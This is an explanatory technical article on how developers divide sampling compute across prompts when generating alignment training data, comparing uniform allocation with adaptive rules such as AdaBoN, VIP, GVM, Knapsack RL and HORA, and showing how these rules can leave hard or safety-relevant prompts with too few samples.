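# Allocating compute across prompts when generating alignment training data

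## How alignment training data is generated and what there is to allocate

In alignment training, a developer adjusts a language model so that its responses are helpful, honest and safe. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Some of the data for alignment training comes from human writers, but much of it comes from the model itself. The developer gives the model a set of prompts, has it generate several responses to each, scores the responses and trains the model on the result.

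Generating responses takes a lot of computation because a model produces text one token at a time, so the developer has to decide how many responses to generate for each prompt. Developers usually generate the same number for every prompt. Researchers have proposed adaptive methods that generate more responses for some prompts than for others, depending on how the first few turn out. These methods can save a good deal of computation, but they can also leave some prompts with little or no training data, which is a serious problem if those prompts test safety.

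A sample is one response that the model generates for a prompt. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward, a sample is usually called a rollout. A prompt's success rate, p, is the probability that a single sample for it is acceptable, meaning correct for a mathematics problem and safe for a prompt that tests safety.

### The loop and its common forms

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the process as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model toward the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions. A program can score the answers by comparing the final answer with a known one in mathematics, or by running tests on code. Where no program can judge the response, developers train a reward model, a second model that scores responses as people would judge them. *DeepSeek-R1*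 (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model for safety trained on 106,000 prompts, each paired with a response labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

Rejection sampling is the simplest use of these scores. The developer generates a batch of responses, discards those that fail the check, and fine-tunes the model on the rest as if a person had written them. For *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 samples for each of 100 counting problems, 19,200 in all, and kept the 7,961 that were correct after removing exact duplicates. Of the 100 problems, 34 were hard, meaning that the model had solved them at most once in eight earlier attempts. These supplied only 595 of the remaining samples. Sampling every problem equally therefore gave the hard problems about a third of the samples but only about 7% of the resulting data.

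Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to each prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The selected responses can serve as fine-tuning data, though companies also use Best-of-N to answer users directly, without any training. A variant keeps two responses, a better one and a worse one. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization then train the model to raise the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

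The third form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is a reinforcement learning method that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It discards nothing in advance. The model generates a group of G responses to one prompt, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO converts the reward into an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

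Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58, so the update pushes the model toward the two passing responses and away from the six failing ones. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) These eight responses take as much compute to generate as any others, but their rewards contribute nothing to the update.

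Bay and Yearick (2026) derived the update between these extremes in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of the G responses pass, the update points from the failed responses toward the successful ones and is scaled by √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, that multiplier is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when only one does, and zero when all pass or all fail. So with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO needs mixed groups, which contain at least one pass and one fail.

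### The budget, and why equal shares are the default

The budget is the total number of samples the developer can generate for a set of prompts. Uniform allocation divides it equally among the prompts. The number of samples per prompt varies a lot in practice. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives about 8 rollouts per prompt as typical for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI used 16 for each of 32 questions at every training step, or 512 in total, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. For rejection sampling, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports successful implementations with 10 to 30 or more per prompt. Bay and Yearick note that developers often set the group size (the number of samples per prompt) by convention rather than by calculation.

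Raman, Asi and Kale (2026) point out in *AdaBoN* that uniform allocation is minimax optimal when a developer knows nothing about the prompts and must fix the number of responses for each in advance. No other fixed split has a better worst case, since any prompt that gets a smaller share might be the one that needed more. Equal shares are also fast, because a developer who knows all the numbers beforehand can generate every response in parallel, whereas an adaptive method must wait for some results before requesting more samples.

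The argument for equal shares weakens once a few results are available. Raman and colleagues, who study Best-of-N at inference time, give an example with two prompts and 50 samples, where the goal is at least one success on each prompt. One prompt has a success rate of 95% and the other 5%. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. If each prompt gets 10 samples first and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt still has no success, the expected number rises to 1.87. The easy prompt almost never needs its last 15 samples, so they are more useful on the hard one. The first few samples in such a scheme are pilot samples, which are used to find out which prompts need more.

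### Bandits

Splitting a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality is called the multi-armed bandit problem, and it has a large theory. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown average payouts, puts in one coin at a time, and sees only the payout of the machine just played.

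Each machine is an option, or "arm". Exploitation means playing the machine that has paid best so far, and exploration means trying another that might be better. A gambler who only exploits can get stuck on a mediocre machine because a better one paid badly at first, while one who only explores never benefits from what they have learned.

Theorists measure performance by regret, the shortfall against someone who knew the best machine from the beginning. If the best machine has mean payout μ*, the usual version of regret after n coins is

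n × μ* − (the sum of the mean payouts of the machines played, on average over repeated runs)

If one machine pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.4, a gambler who puts 30 of 100 coins into the worse machine has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6. With a good bandit algorithm, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of plays, because the algorithm chooses the worse machine less and less often.

### Where the textbook problem stops fitting

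*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025), which also studies models in use rather than in training, treats allocation as a bandit problem in which each prompt is an option and each sample is one play. The textbook goal of maximizing total payoff does not suit this problem, because a learner would find the prompt with the highest success rate and sample it until the budget ran out, leaving the developer with thousands of correct answers to one easy question. A related branch of bandit theory aims to identify the best options, but Zuo and Zhu observe that this would only pick out the easy prompts. Their own objective counts the prompts that receive at least one correct response, so an easy prompt can add only one to the count, however many samples it gets.

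Returns therefore diminish within each prompt, whereas the hundredth coin put into a slot machine yields as much on average as the first. If a prompt has a success rate of 30%, the first sample raises the chance of having a correct answer by 30 percentage points, the second by 21 and the third by about 15. Raman and colleagues proved more generally that, for any reward distribution with a finite mean, the expected best reward rises with the number of samples, and each increase is no larger than the one before. GRPO is a slight exception because it learns from differences in reward between samples of the same prompt, so a single sample provides no training signal.

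Success rates can also change during training. In a single round of rejection sampling the model is fixed, so success rates stay constant. GRPO samples from the current model, and every update can change them. In one long run, Li and colleagues found that almost every group contained only failures early on, and that up to 40% of groups contained only successes late in training. Bandit theory has tools for changing payoffs. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes non-stationary bandits, whose payoffs drift over time, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe bandits in which playing an option changes only that option. Language model training fits neither type neatly, because training on one algebra problem can change the success rate on many others. An estimate from an earlier pass through the data may therefore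 be out of date even if the prompt hasn't been sampled since.

### Coverage, and which prompts are at stake

If each prompt needs its own usable examples, the natural measure of a finished dataset is coverage, the share of prompts with at least one usable example. Chaudhry's dataset had a correct sample for 95 of its 100 problems, so its coverage was 95%. The other five problems had 960 samples in total, and none of them was correct.

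Which prompts are represented in the training data depends on how responses are selected as well as how they are sampled. Lambert's textbook gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five training examples, one per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall also gives five examples, but two are for the third prompt and none are for the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6.

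One can also count coverage by kind of situation instead of by prompt, and the two counts can differ widely. If a set of 10,000 prompts includes three in Welsh and all three end up without an example, coverage of Welsh falls to zero while coverage by prompt falls by only 0.03 percentage points.

Discussions of neglected prompts often run together three properties that need separating:

- A hard prompt has a low success rate. An example is an olympiad geometry problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.
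- A rare prompt belongs to a kind that seldom appears in the prompt set, such as a request in Welsh to adapt a recipe from four people to six.
- A safety-relevant prompt is one where a bad response could do harm, such as a request for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details.

A prompt can have any combination of these. The Welsh recipe is rare, but a capable model may get it right nearly every time. If so, the prompt is easy and one sample is enough. The geometry problem may be one of thousands like it. A safety-relevant prompt can be hard, if it uses a trick that usually defeats the model's training, or look very easy.

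A model might handle the request for a fraudulent email safely 99.9% of the time, a higher success rate than for most arithmetic questions. Eight pilot samples would then all be safe more than 99% of the time, and it would take almost 700 samples to have an even chance of seeing at least one failure. The effect on training depends on the method, as the arithmetic for eight samples shows.

| Success rate of the prompt | Chance of at least one acceptable response (enough for rejection sampling) | Chance of a mixed group (needed for GRPO) |
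|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.8% |

Rejection sampling covers the fraudulent-email prompt almost immediately, because it soon produces a safe example. The same prompt provides almost no training signal for GRPO, because the model rarely samples the unsafe response that training should make less likely. Preference pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one have the same problem. A coverage metric that counts acceptable responses would not detect this problem.

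Prompts of this sort are common, at least for small open models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, using its most probable wording. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Another model judged the responses, and over that many samples even a very low false-alarm rate could wrongly flag many requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so a constant rate of false alarms cannot account for most of the Llama figure.

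Failures this rare still matter because models are used so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a model fails on a request 1 time in 1,000 and receives that request a million times, it will give about a thousand harmful responses.

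An adaptive method doesn't have these labels unless someone supplies them. It uses only a handful of scores per prompt to estimate where more samples would be useful. The question is therefore which rules take samples away from hard prompts, rare prompts, or safety-relevant prompts whose failures are too infrequent to show up in the first few samples.

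## The rules that decide which prompts get extra samples

An adaptive rule starts from an objective, which is the quantity the developer wants to maximize or minimize with a fixed number of samples. Given an estimate of each prompt's success rate or rewards, the developer can calculate how many samples each prompt should get. Researchers have tried several objectives: the best reward found for each prompt, the noise in the training update, the amount the model is likely to learn, and the chance of a first success. These objectives give hard prompts very different shares of the samples.

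### The best reward for each prompt

For Best-of-N, a natural objective is the sum of every prompt's top score. Raman and colleagues designed a two-round method, AdaBoN (Adaptive Best-of-N), to maximize the expected sum.

In the first round, the language model generates the same number of pilot samples for every prompt, and a reward model scores them. AdaBoN estimates each prompt's reward distribution from these scores using kernel density estimation, which replaces each score with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. It then draws simulated scores from the estimate to calculate the average best reward after one more sample, two more, and so on. The simulation takes little compute because it needs no new responses from the language model.

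A sample's marginal gain is how much it is expected to raise the prompt's best reward. AdaBoN assigns the next sample to the prompt with the largest marginal gain, recalculates, and repeats until it has assigned the whole budget. The model then generates the second round of responses in parallel, so the developer waits for results only once before this final batch.

This one-at-a-time procedure is a greedy algorithm. Diminishing returns prevent a mistake that greedy algorithms can make, which is to take a small gain now and miss a larger one later. Suppose the best reward so far for a prompt is M. A new response with reward X adds X − M if X is greater than M, and nothing otherwise. Since M can only go up, the same response never adds more if it arrives later.

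Now compare the greedy split with any other split of the same budget. The other split must give at least one prompt more samples and at least one prompt fewer. The samples it adds are ones the greedy algorithm passed over, and the samples it removes had gains at least as large. The exchange cannot raise the total. (This holds when the marginal gains are exact. AdaBoN only has estimates, so Raman and colleagues describe the greedy step as a heuristic in practice.)

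The calculation is simpler when rewards are pass or fail. After n samples, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the marginal gain of the next sample is

p(1 − p)ⁿ

This is the chance that the first n samples all fail and the next one passes. Suppose the two prompts from earlier, with success rates of 95% and 5%, share 50 samples. If each gets 25, the easy prompt is almost certain to have at least one pass. The hard prompt has a 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28, probability of having none, so the expected number of prompts solved is about 1.72.

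With 10 pilot samples each, the easy prompt is again practically certain to pass. The hard prompt passes during the pilots about 40% of the time. If it doesn't, it gets all 30 remaining samples, so it stays unsolved only if all 40 samples fail. That happens with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so the expected number of solved prompts is 1.87.

If a developer knew both success rates in advance, the greedy algorithm would give 2 samples to the easy prompt and 48 to the hard one, raising the expected result slightly to 1.91. Using pilots achieves most of the available improvement but gives the easy prompt eight unnecessary samples. Adaptation also matters less when samples are plentiful. With 50 samples per prompt instead of 25, equal shares already reach 1.92.

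With a real-valued reward model, a prompt gets more samples when its next response has a good chance of scoring well above the current best. If every response to a hard prompt scores about −3, more samples are unlikely to help, so the prompt gets few of them. A prompt with scores spread from 1 to 6 gets more. For one pairing of language model and reward model, Raman and colleagues found that most prompts had a long tail of bad responses and little chance of a response much better than the typical one, so giving every prompt the same number of samples was close to optimal.

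Adding rewards across prompts also raises a problem of scale, because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Raman and colleagues note that the exact values are often meaningless. A prompt can therefore get extra samples just because its scores happen to be widely spread. AdaBoN's default settings limit this effect by spending 75% of the budget on pilot samples. With an average of 120 samples per prompt, every prompt gets at least 90, and only the remaining quarter of the budget can be divided unevenly.

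### The noise in the training update

Reinforcement learning uses the responses to compute a gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters. A different random set of responses to the same prompts would give a somewhat different gradient. The variance of the gradient measures the size of these differences, and a lower variance makes training steadier.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, allocate samples to minimize this variance. They call their method VIP, for Variance-Informed Predictive allocation. They derive formulas for two close relatives of GRPO, and the simpler one is for RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. With n samples, a prompt contributes a variance of

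4σ²p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how unpredictable the reward is. It is largest at a success rate of 50% and falls to zero when the model always passes or always fails. The σ² term is the variance in gradient size across responses. Nguyen and colleagues assume it is the same for all prompts after running a statistical test. The 4 appears because they score a pass as 1 and a fail as −1.

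To minimize the total, one more sample must reduce the variance by the same amount on every prompt. Otherwise, moving a sample from one prompt to another would help. Since the reduction is proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1)², making it equal across prompts gives

n − 1 ∝ √(p(1 − p))

After the first sample, each prompt's share of the additional samples is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. Prompts with success rates of 50%, 10% and 1% get additional samples in a ratio of about 5 to 3 to 1. The formula is symmetric, so a prompt the model solves 1% of the time gets the same share as one it solves 99% of the time.

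The second algorithm, Dr. GRPO, is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Its variance is proportional to p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n², so the square-root rule is only approximate, though it is close when groups are large. VIP also requires at least three samples for every prompt because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, a smaller group is unlikely to contain both passes and fails. The minimum also keeps the calculation well behaved, because the Dr. GRPO formula has diminishing returns only from three samples upward.

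However, low gradient variance does not imply useful learning. When the model almost always fails a prompt, the gradient is nearly always zero, so its variance is very low and the formula gives the prompt few samples. A developer who hopes to find a rare success would give it many.

VIP predicts success rates without pilot samples. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar prompts have similar success rates. Every prompt starts at a predicted 50%. Each training step then updates the predictions for the prompts just sampled and for similar ones, including those that haven't been sampled recently.

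Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, also minimize gradient variance, but their rule, GVM, gives hard prompts more samples. They derive it for rejection sampling, where only the correct responses are used for training. If a prompt gets n samples, about np of them are correct. Yao and colleagues show that the prompt's contribution to the variance is at most

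G² / (np)

Here G is the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly a correct response to that prompt would change the model. The same reasoning as before gives the best split. One more sample reduces the bound by an amount proportional to G²/(pn²), and this must be equal across prompts, so

n ∝ G / √p

Under Yao and colleagues' rule, a prompt with a 1% success rate would get ten times as many samples as one the model always solves, if the two prompts' gradient norms were equal. VIP's rule differs because, in its setting, a prompt that produces only failures adds nothing to the update and therefore little noise. Yao and colleagues want every prompt to count fully toward the gradient, whatever its success rate. When a prompt has only one or two correct responses, their estimate scales those up to represent the whole prompt, which also scales up the noise.

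Hard prompts still end up with fewer usable examples. A prompt with a 5% success rate gets about 3.2 times as many samples as one with a 50% success rate, but only about a third as many correct responses. To equalize correct responses, each prompt's share of samples would have to be proportional to 1/p, where p is its success rate.

The rule so far has an obvious weakness, since the share grows without limit as p approaches zero. Yao and colleagues point out that some prompts are entirely beyond the model, and that others have a wrong reference answer, so that no response can be marked correct. They therefore reduce the weight of prompts with very low success rates, and the final rule is

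n ∝ G / √(p + α/p^(β−1))

The constants α and β set the strength of the penalty. Yao and colleagues use α = 0.001 and β = 2 in their experiments, which makes the added term 0.001/p. This term hardly matters at a success rate of 50%, where it is 0.002, but at 0.1% it is 1, a thousand times larger than p itself. With these settings and equal gradient norms, a prompt's share rises as its success rate falls to about 3%, then drops toward zero as the rate falls further.

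For success rates of 0.1%, 5%, 30%, 50% and 95%, the relative weights are about 1.0, 3.8, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0. Without the penalty, the first weight would be about 32, and the prompt that the model almost never solves would dominate the budget. With the penalty, that prompt gets about the same weight as one the model almost always solves.

Yao and colleagues estimate p and G from pilot samples and update the shares every ten training steps. They find that gradient norms tend to be larger for prompts with lower success rates, with exceptions, so moderately hard prompts will usually get an even larger share than these weights suggest.

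### How much the model is likely to learn

Li and colleagues try to measure learning directly. Their method, Knapsack RL, takes its name from a classic puzzle: given items with different weights and values, which should go into a bag that can carry only so much? Each possible item is a prompt together with a number of samples. Its weight is the number of samples, and its value is the expected learning. The bag's capacity is the total budget. Li and colleagues define the value of giving N samples to a prompt as

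(1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ) × p(1 − p)²

The first part is the probability of the mixed group that GRPO needs, in which at least one response passes and at least one fails. For N responses to a prompt with success rate p, this probability is 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eight samples, a prompt with a 5% success rate has only a 34% chance of producing a mixed group.

One can also ask how many samples it takes to get a mixed group. If the first sample is a failure, the model needs on average another 1/p samples to produce a pass. If the first is a pass, it needs another 1/(1 − p) to produce a failure. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an average of

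1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

Getting a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, takes an average of three samples at a success rate of 50% and 100 at 1%. A developer who wants to be fairly confident of getting one would need more than the average, because an unlucky run can last much longer. Li and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of a mixed group at a success rate of 1% takes 229 samples, far more than the usual eight. The same figures apply at 99%, where failures are rare instead of successes. At 0.1% or 99.9%, a 90% chance takes about 2,300 samples.

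The second part of the formula, p(1 − p)², estimates how much the success rate would rise after a useful update. Li and colleagues derive it from a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Each answer has a score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. The derivation has three steps:

1. Training on a correct answer that has probability p raises its score by 1 − p, so the score rises more if the answer was unlikely.
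2. A small rise in the score increases the answer's probability by p(1 − p) times that rise. The effect is weak if the answer is very rare or almost certain.
3. Multiplying the two gives an increase of about p(1 − p)².

The result is largest when p is one third. At that level, the model has plenty of room to improve but already succeeds often enough for training to reinforce its successes. Unlike VIP's formula, this one gives hard prompts higher scores than equally extreme easy ones. A prompt with a success rate of 5% scores 19 times as high as one at 95%.

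The formula gives only a rough measure of a prompt's value. Its derivation leaves out a second term, which comes from lowering the scores of wrong answers. That term is small if the model spreads its mistakes over many answers, but it can double the estimate if the model keeps making the same mistake. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't count what the model learns from a hard prompt that helps elsewhere. Li and colleagues call the approximation idealized and leave better measures of value to later work.

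Because the value depends on both difficulty and the number of samples, quite different combinations can have about the same value. In an example from Li and colleagues, 4 samples at a success rate of 35%, 8 samples at 52% and 16 samples at 19% each have a value of about 0.12.

Knapsack RL bases its estimates on each prompt's success rate in the previous pass through the training data. It therefore needs no separate pilots, but the estimates may be out of date. Every prompt gets between 2 and 128 samples. Two is the smallest number that can include both a success and a failure, and the minimum protects prompts whose estimates are wrong. The maximum mainly keeps the calculation fast. The formula gives an estimated value of zero to prompts with no recorded success, and Li and colleagues handle these with a separate rule.

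### The chance of a first success

*Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hit-Utility Optimal Rollout Allocation (HORA). Like AdaBoN, HORA starts with pilot samples and then assigns the rest of the budget greedily. It aims to maximize the expected number of prompts that get at least one correct response from the additional samples. A prompt's hit utility is the probability that it gets at least one such response.

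If the success rate p were known, the hit utility of k additional samples would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. But eight pilot samples give little information about a hard prompt's success rate. Eight failures in a row are nearly certain at a success rate of 0.1%, and also happen 43% of the time at 10%. HORA therefore uses the whole range of possible success rates, weighting each by how well it fits the pilot results.

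The estimate starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the pilots. After c passes in eight pilots, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters a = 1 + c and b = 9 − c, and its mean is (c + 1)/10. A prompt with no passes has an estimated success rate of 10%, and one with eight passes has an estimate of 90%. The prior matters most for prompts with no passes, because they would get no more samples if their raw estimate of zero were used.

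The first additional sample has a marginal gain of a/(a + b), which is just the estimated success rate. After a prompt has been assigned k additional samples, the gain from the next one is the previous gain multiplied by

(b + k − 1) / (a + b + k)

This number is always below 1, so returns diminish and the greedy split is optimal.

Suppose three prompts have 0, 4 and 8 passes in eight pilot samples each, and 72 samples remain. The first additional sample would have a gain of 0.1 on the hard prompt, 0.5 on the middle one and 0.9 on the easy one, so it goes to the easy prompt. That sample very probably succeeds, so a second one there would have a gain of only 0.08. The next three samples go to the middle prompt, with gains of 0.5, 0.23 and 0.11. The hard prompt then gets its first additional sample.

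From then on, the hard prompt gets most of the extra samples. The final split is 57 samples for the hard prompt, 11 for the middle one and 4 for the easy one. With only 12 extra samples, the split would be less extreme, at 6, 4 and 2.

The hard prompt keeps getting samples because its success rate is so uncertain. If HORA used a fixed rate of 10%, the first success would probably come fairly early, and the gain from the 57th sample would be about 0.0003. Allowing for much lower rates makes a late first success more likely, which raises the gain to about 0.002, roughly eight times as large.

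HORA can use many samples on prompts that the model will almost never solve, because its uniform prior overestimates their success rates. After a prompt fails all eight pilot samples, the Beta distribution gives an 86% chance that 57 more will include at least one success. If the prompt's true success rate is 0.1%, the chance is less than 6%.

HORA also differs from AdaBoN in how it treats prompts that the model has already solved. With pass-or-fail rewards, AdaBoN's objective cannot increase once a prompt has one pass. HORA counts only successes among the additional samples, so the prompt that passed all eight pilots still gets four more. Wang and colleagues point out that these samples sometimes include a wrong answer. The group is then mixed, and GRPO can learn from it.

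A prompt with more samples could also end up with more influence on training. Wang and colleagues prevent this by averaging over each prompt's responses, so a prompt with 65 responses counts as much as one with 12. In their experiments, they also divide each batch of 60 prompts into four smaller batches and allocate samples separately within each, so any extra samples for a hard prompt must come from the other 14 prompts in its smaller batch.

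### The same five prompts under each rule

Suppose a developer has 160 samples to divide among five prompts with success rates of 0.1%, 5%, 30%, 50% and 95%, and all rewards are pass-or-fail. An equal split would give each prompt 32 samples. The formulas above give the following splits.

| Success rate | AdaBoN's objective | VIP | GVM | Knapsack RL | HORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 52 |
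| 5% | 78 | 25 | 67 | 90 | 52 |
| 30% | 17 | 51 | 32 | 22 | 26 |
| 50% | 10 | 55 | 25 | 13 | 18 |
| 95% | 3 | 25 | 18 | 33 | 12 |

The first four columns assume that the developer knows the success rates exactly. VIP uses the RLOO formula, and GVM uses equal gradient norms with the penalty settings from Yao and colleagues' experiments. HORA's figures include eight pilot samples per prompt and assume the most likely pilot results, which are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 8 passes.

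The prompt with a 5% success rate gets more than an equal share under every rule except VIP, which gives it as many samples as the 95% prompt. The 0.1% prompt gets 52 samples under AdaBoN's objective and under HORA, but only 2 under Knapsack RL, the minimum allowed. HORA gives the two hardest prompts the same number because they have the same record of eight failures. With 52 samples, the 0.1% prompt has only about a 5% chance of at least one correct response, compared with 93% for the 5% prompt.

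Knapsack RL gives 33 samples to the 95% prompt and only 13 to the 50% prompt, although its formula assigns far more value to learning from the 50% prompt. The 50% prompt is almost certain to have a mixed group after 13 samples, so more would add very little. Failures on the 95% prompt are rare enough that extra samples still noticeably improve the chance of a mixed group.

The allocation also depends on the size of the budget. With 40 samples instead of 160, AdaBoN's objective would give the 0.1% prompt nothing. The first sample on that prompt has a marginal gain of only 0.001, and the other four prompts offer larger gains until they have received 105 samples in total. After that, nearly every further sample goes to the 0.1% prompt. Under Knapsack RL, the smaller budget would reduce the 95% prompt from 33 samples to the minimum of 2.

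All five rules give few samples to a safety prompt that the model handles correctly 99.9% of the time. If such a prompt replaced the 95% prompt, it would get between 2 and 18 samples, fewer than the 32 in an equal split. This hardly matters for rejection sampling, but GRPO would need 2,300 samples for a good chance of a mixed group, and none of these rules would allocate close to that many.

Whether an adaptive method gives hard prompts more or fewer samples therefore depends on its objective, and sometimes on a single setting. With α at 0.001, GVM gives the 5% prompt almost four times as many samples as the 95% prompt. Raising α to 0.1, with nothing else changed, would give the 5% prompt fewer samples than the 95% prompt.

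## When a rule gives up on a prompt, and what prevents it

Most of the splits in the table above assume that the developer knows each prompt's success rate. In practice the developer has to estimate it from a few samples, and an unlucky estimate can leave a prompt with no further samples. Some rules also stop sampling certain prompts on purpose, because their designers expect the samples to be wasted. Either way, a dropped prompt produces no new results, so nothing corrects the decision if it was wrong.

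### Prompts with no successes so far

In the two-prompt example from Raman and colleagues, the hard prompt has a success rate of 5% and gets ten pilot samples. The chance that all ten fail is about 60%. The simplest estimate of the success rate, passes divided by samples, is then zero. The table gives the chance that every pilot fails for other success rates and numbers of pilots.

| Success rate | No passes in 8 pilots | No passes in 10 | No passes in 32 |
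|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 90% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 60% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 35% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm that uses this raw estimate to maximize the chance of another success never returns to a prompt with an estimate of zero while a prompt with an estimate between 0 and 1 is available. This is because the expected gain from every further sample is zero for the first prompt but always above zero, however tiny, for the second.

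In the HORA example, three prompts have 0, 4 and 8 passes in eight pilots, and 72 samples are left. With raw estimates, the easy prompt gets 1 more sample, the middle one gets 71 and the hard one gets none. The last of those 71 samples has less than one chance in a billion billion of being the first success. With HORA's uniform prior, which keeps every estimate above zero, the hard prompt gets 57 samples.

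GVM has a similar problem. Yao and colleagues estimate the success rate and the gradient norm from pilot samples, using only correct responses for the norm. If no pilot response is correct, they can't measure the norm, and the penalty for very low success rates reduces the prompt's share to zero.

The number of pilots can therefore affect which prompts the model trains on. Yao and colleagues found that training rewards were higher than with equal shares at 8 pilots per prompt, about the same at 16, and lower at 32. They suggest that with more pilots, hard problems are more likely to be solved at least once, which shifts the budget toward them. For example, a problem with a 5% success rate has a 34% chance of being solved at least once in 8 pilots and 81% in 32.

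The same mistake can happen when the pass rate is high. Suppose a model responds safely to a dangerous request 90% of the time. There is a 43% chance that all eight pilot responses are safe, which makes the raw estimate of the pass rate 100%. A rule that looks for groups with both safe and unsafe responses would then treat the prompt as unable to produce one and drop it, even though one response in ten is unsafe.

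### Stopping on purpose

Zuo and Zhu designed a bandit algorithm for deployed models that stops sampling a prompt once it looks solved. It starts with a list of all the prompts. In each round, the model generates one or more new responses to every prompt on the list, and a program or reward model scores them. If a response scores above a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes its prompt from the list. It stops when the list is empty or the budget runs out.

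This procedure, called elimination, helps hard prompts because it drops the easy ones quickly. A prompt with success rate p needs 1/p samples on average for its first success. Elimination needs about 29 samples on average to solve ten prompts with success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Giving each prompt 10 samples would use 100 and still leave the hardest one unsolved 35% of the time. Zuo and Zhu proved that the advantage can grow roughly in proportion to the number of prompts.

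Their experiments also found large gains in coverage:

- On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, elimination raised the coverage of Llama-3.1-8B by 11.1 percentage points at an average of 8 samples per question. Equal shares needed almost four times as many samples to match it.
- On AIME25, a set of 30 harder questions, the gain for Qwen3-4B was 10.8 points at an average of 16 samples.
- On LiveCodeBench, which tests code, the gain for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 10.0 points at an average of 8.

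The gains were smaller when a reward model had to pick the final answer. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B improved by only 1.4 points on MATH-500 with an average of 16 samples.

The quality of the scores also affects how far the budget shifts. In one test with an average of 32 samples per question, Zuo and Zhu split the MATH-500 questions into those that Llama-3.2-1B could solve within 32 samples and those it couldn't. With the true answers available, elimination used about 7 samples per easier question and 85 per harder one. With a reward model, the figures were 23 and 51.

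A reward model can also approve a bad response. The prompt then leaves the list marked as solved, but without a usable example. Zuo and Zhu's proof assumes this never happens. The assumption is reasonable for mathematics with known answers, but much less so for judgments about whether a response is safe.

Basic elimination keeps sampling a prompt until it is solved, which is a weakness if many prompts are impossible. When Zuo and Zhu tested it on the MATH-500 questions that remained unsolved after 16 samples, both elimination and equal shares did poorly. A variant did much better by giving more samples to prompts with more varied responses, as measured by entropy, and to prompts with few samples so far. Zuo and Zhu also capped the samples per prompt so that no single prompt could use up the budget.

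The variant worked because the model's responses to unsolvable questions were often incomplete or badly formatted, which made them less varied. Zuo and Zhu counted a question as unsolvable if 500 samples produced no correct answer. Low variety is a useful clue for a small model doing mathematics, but it may not carry over to other tasks. If a model responds to a dangerous request in the same harmful way almost every time, its responses also have low entropy, and the variant would tend to move samples away from a prompt that badly needs a safe example.

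### What stopping saves

There is a good case for giving up on some prompts, because samples spent on an impossible prompt bring no benefit. Suppose two prompts have failed all their pilots and 40 samples remain. One has a success rate of 5% and the other is impossible. If each gets 20 samples, the first prompt has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the first prompt gets all 40, the chance is 87%.

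A prompt with a wrong reference answer is worse than an impossible one, because drawing more samples can add mistakes to the training data. Rejection sampling keeps responses that match the reference answer, even when that answer is wrong.

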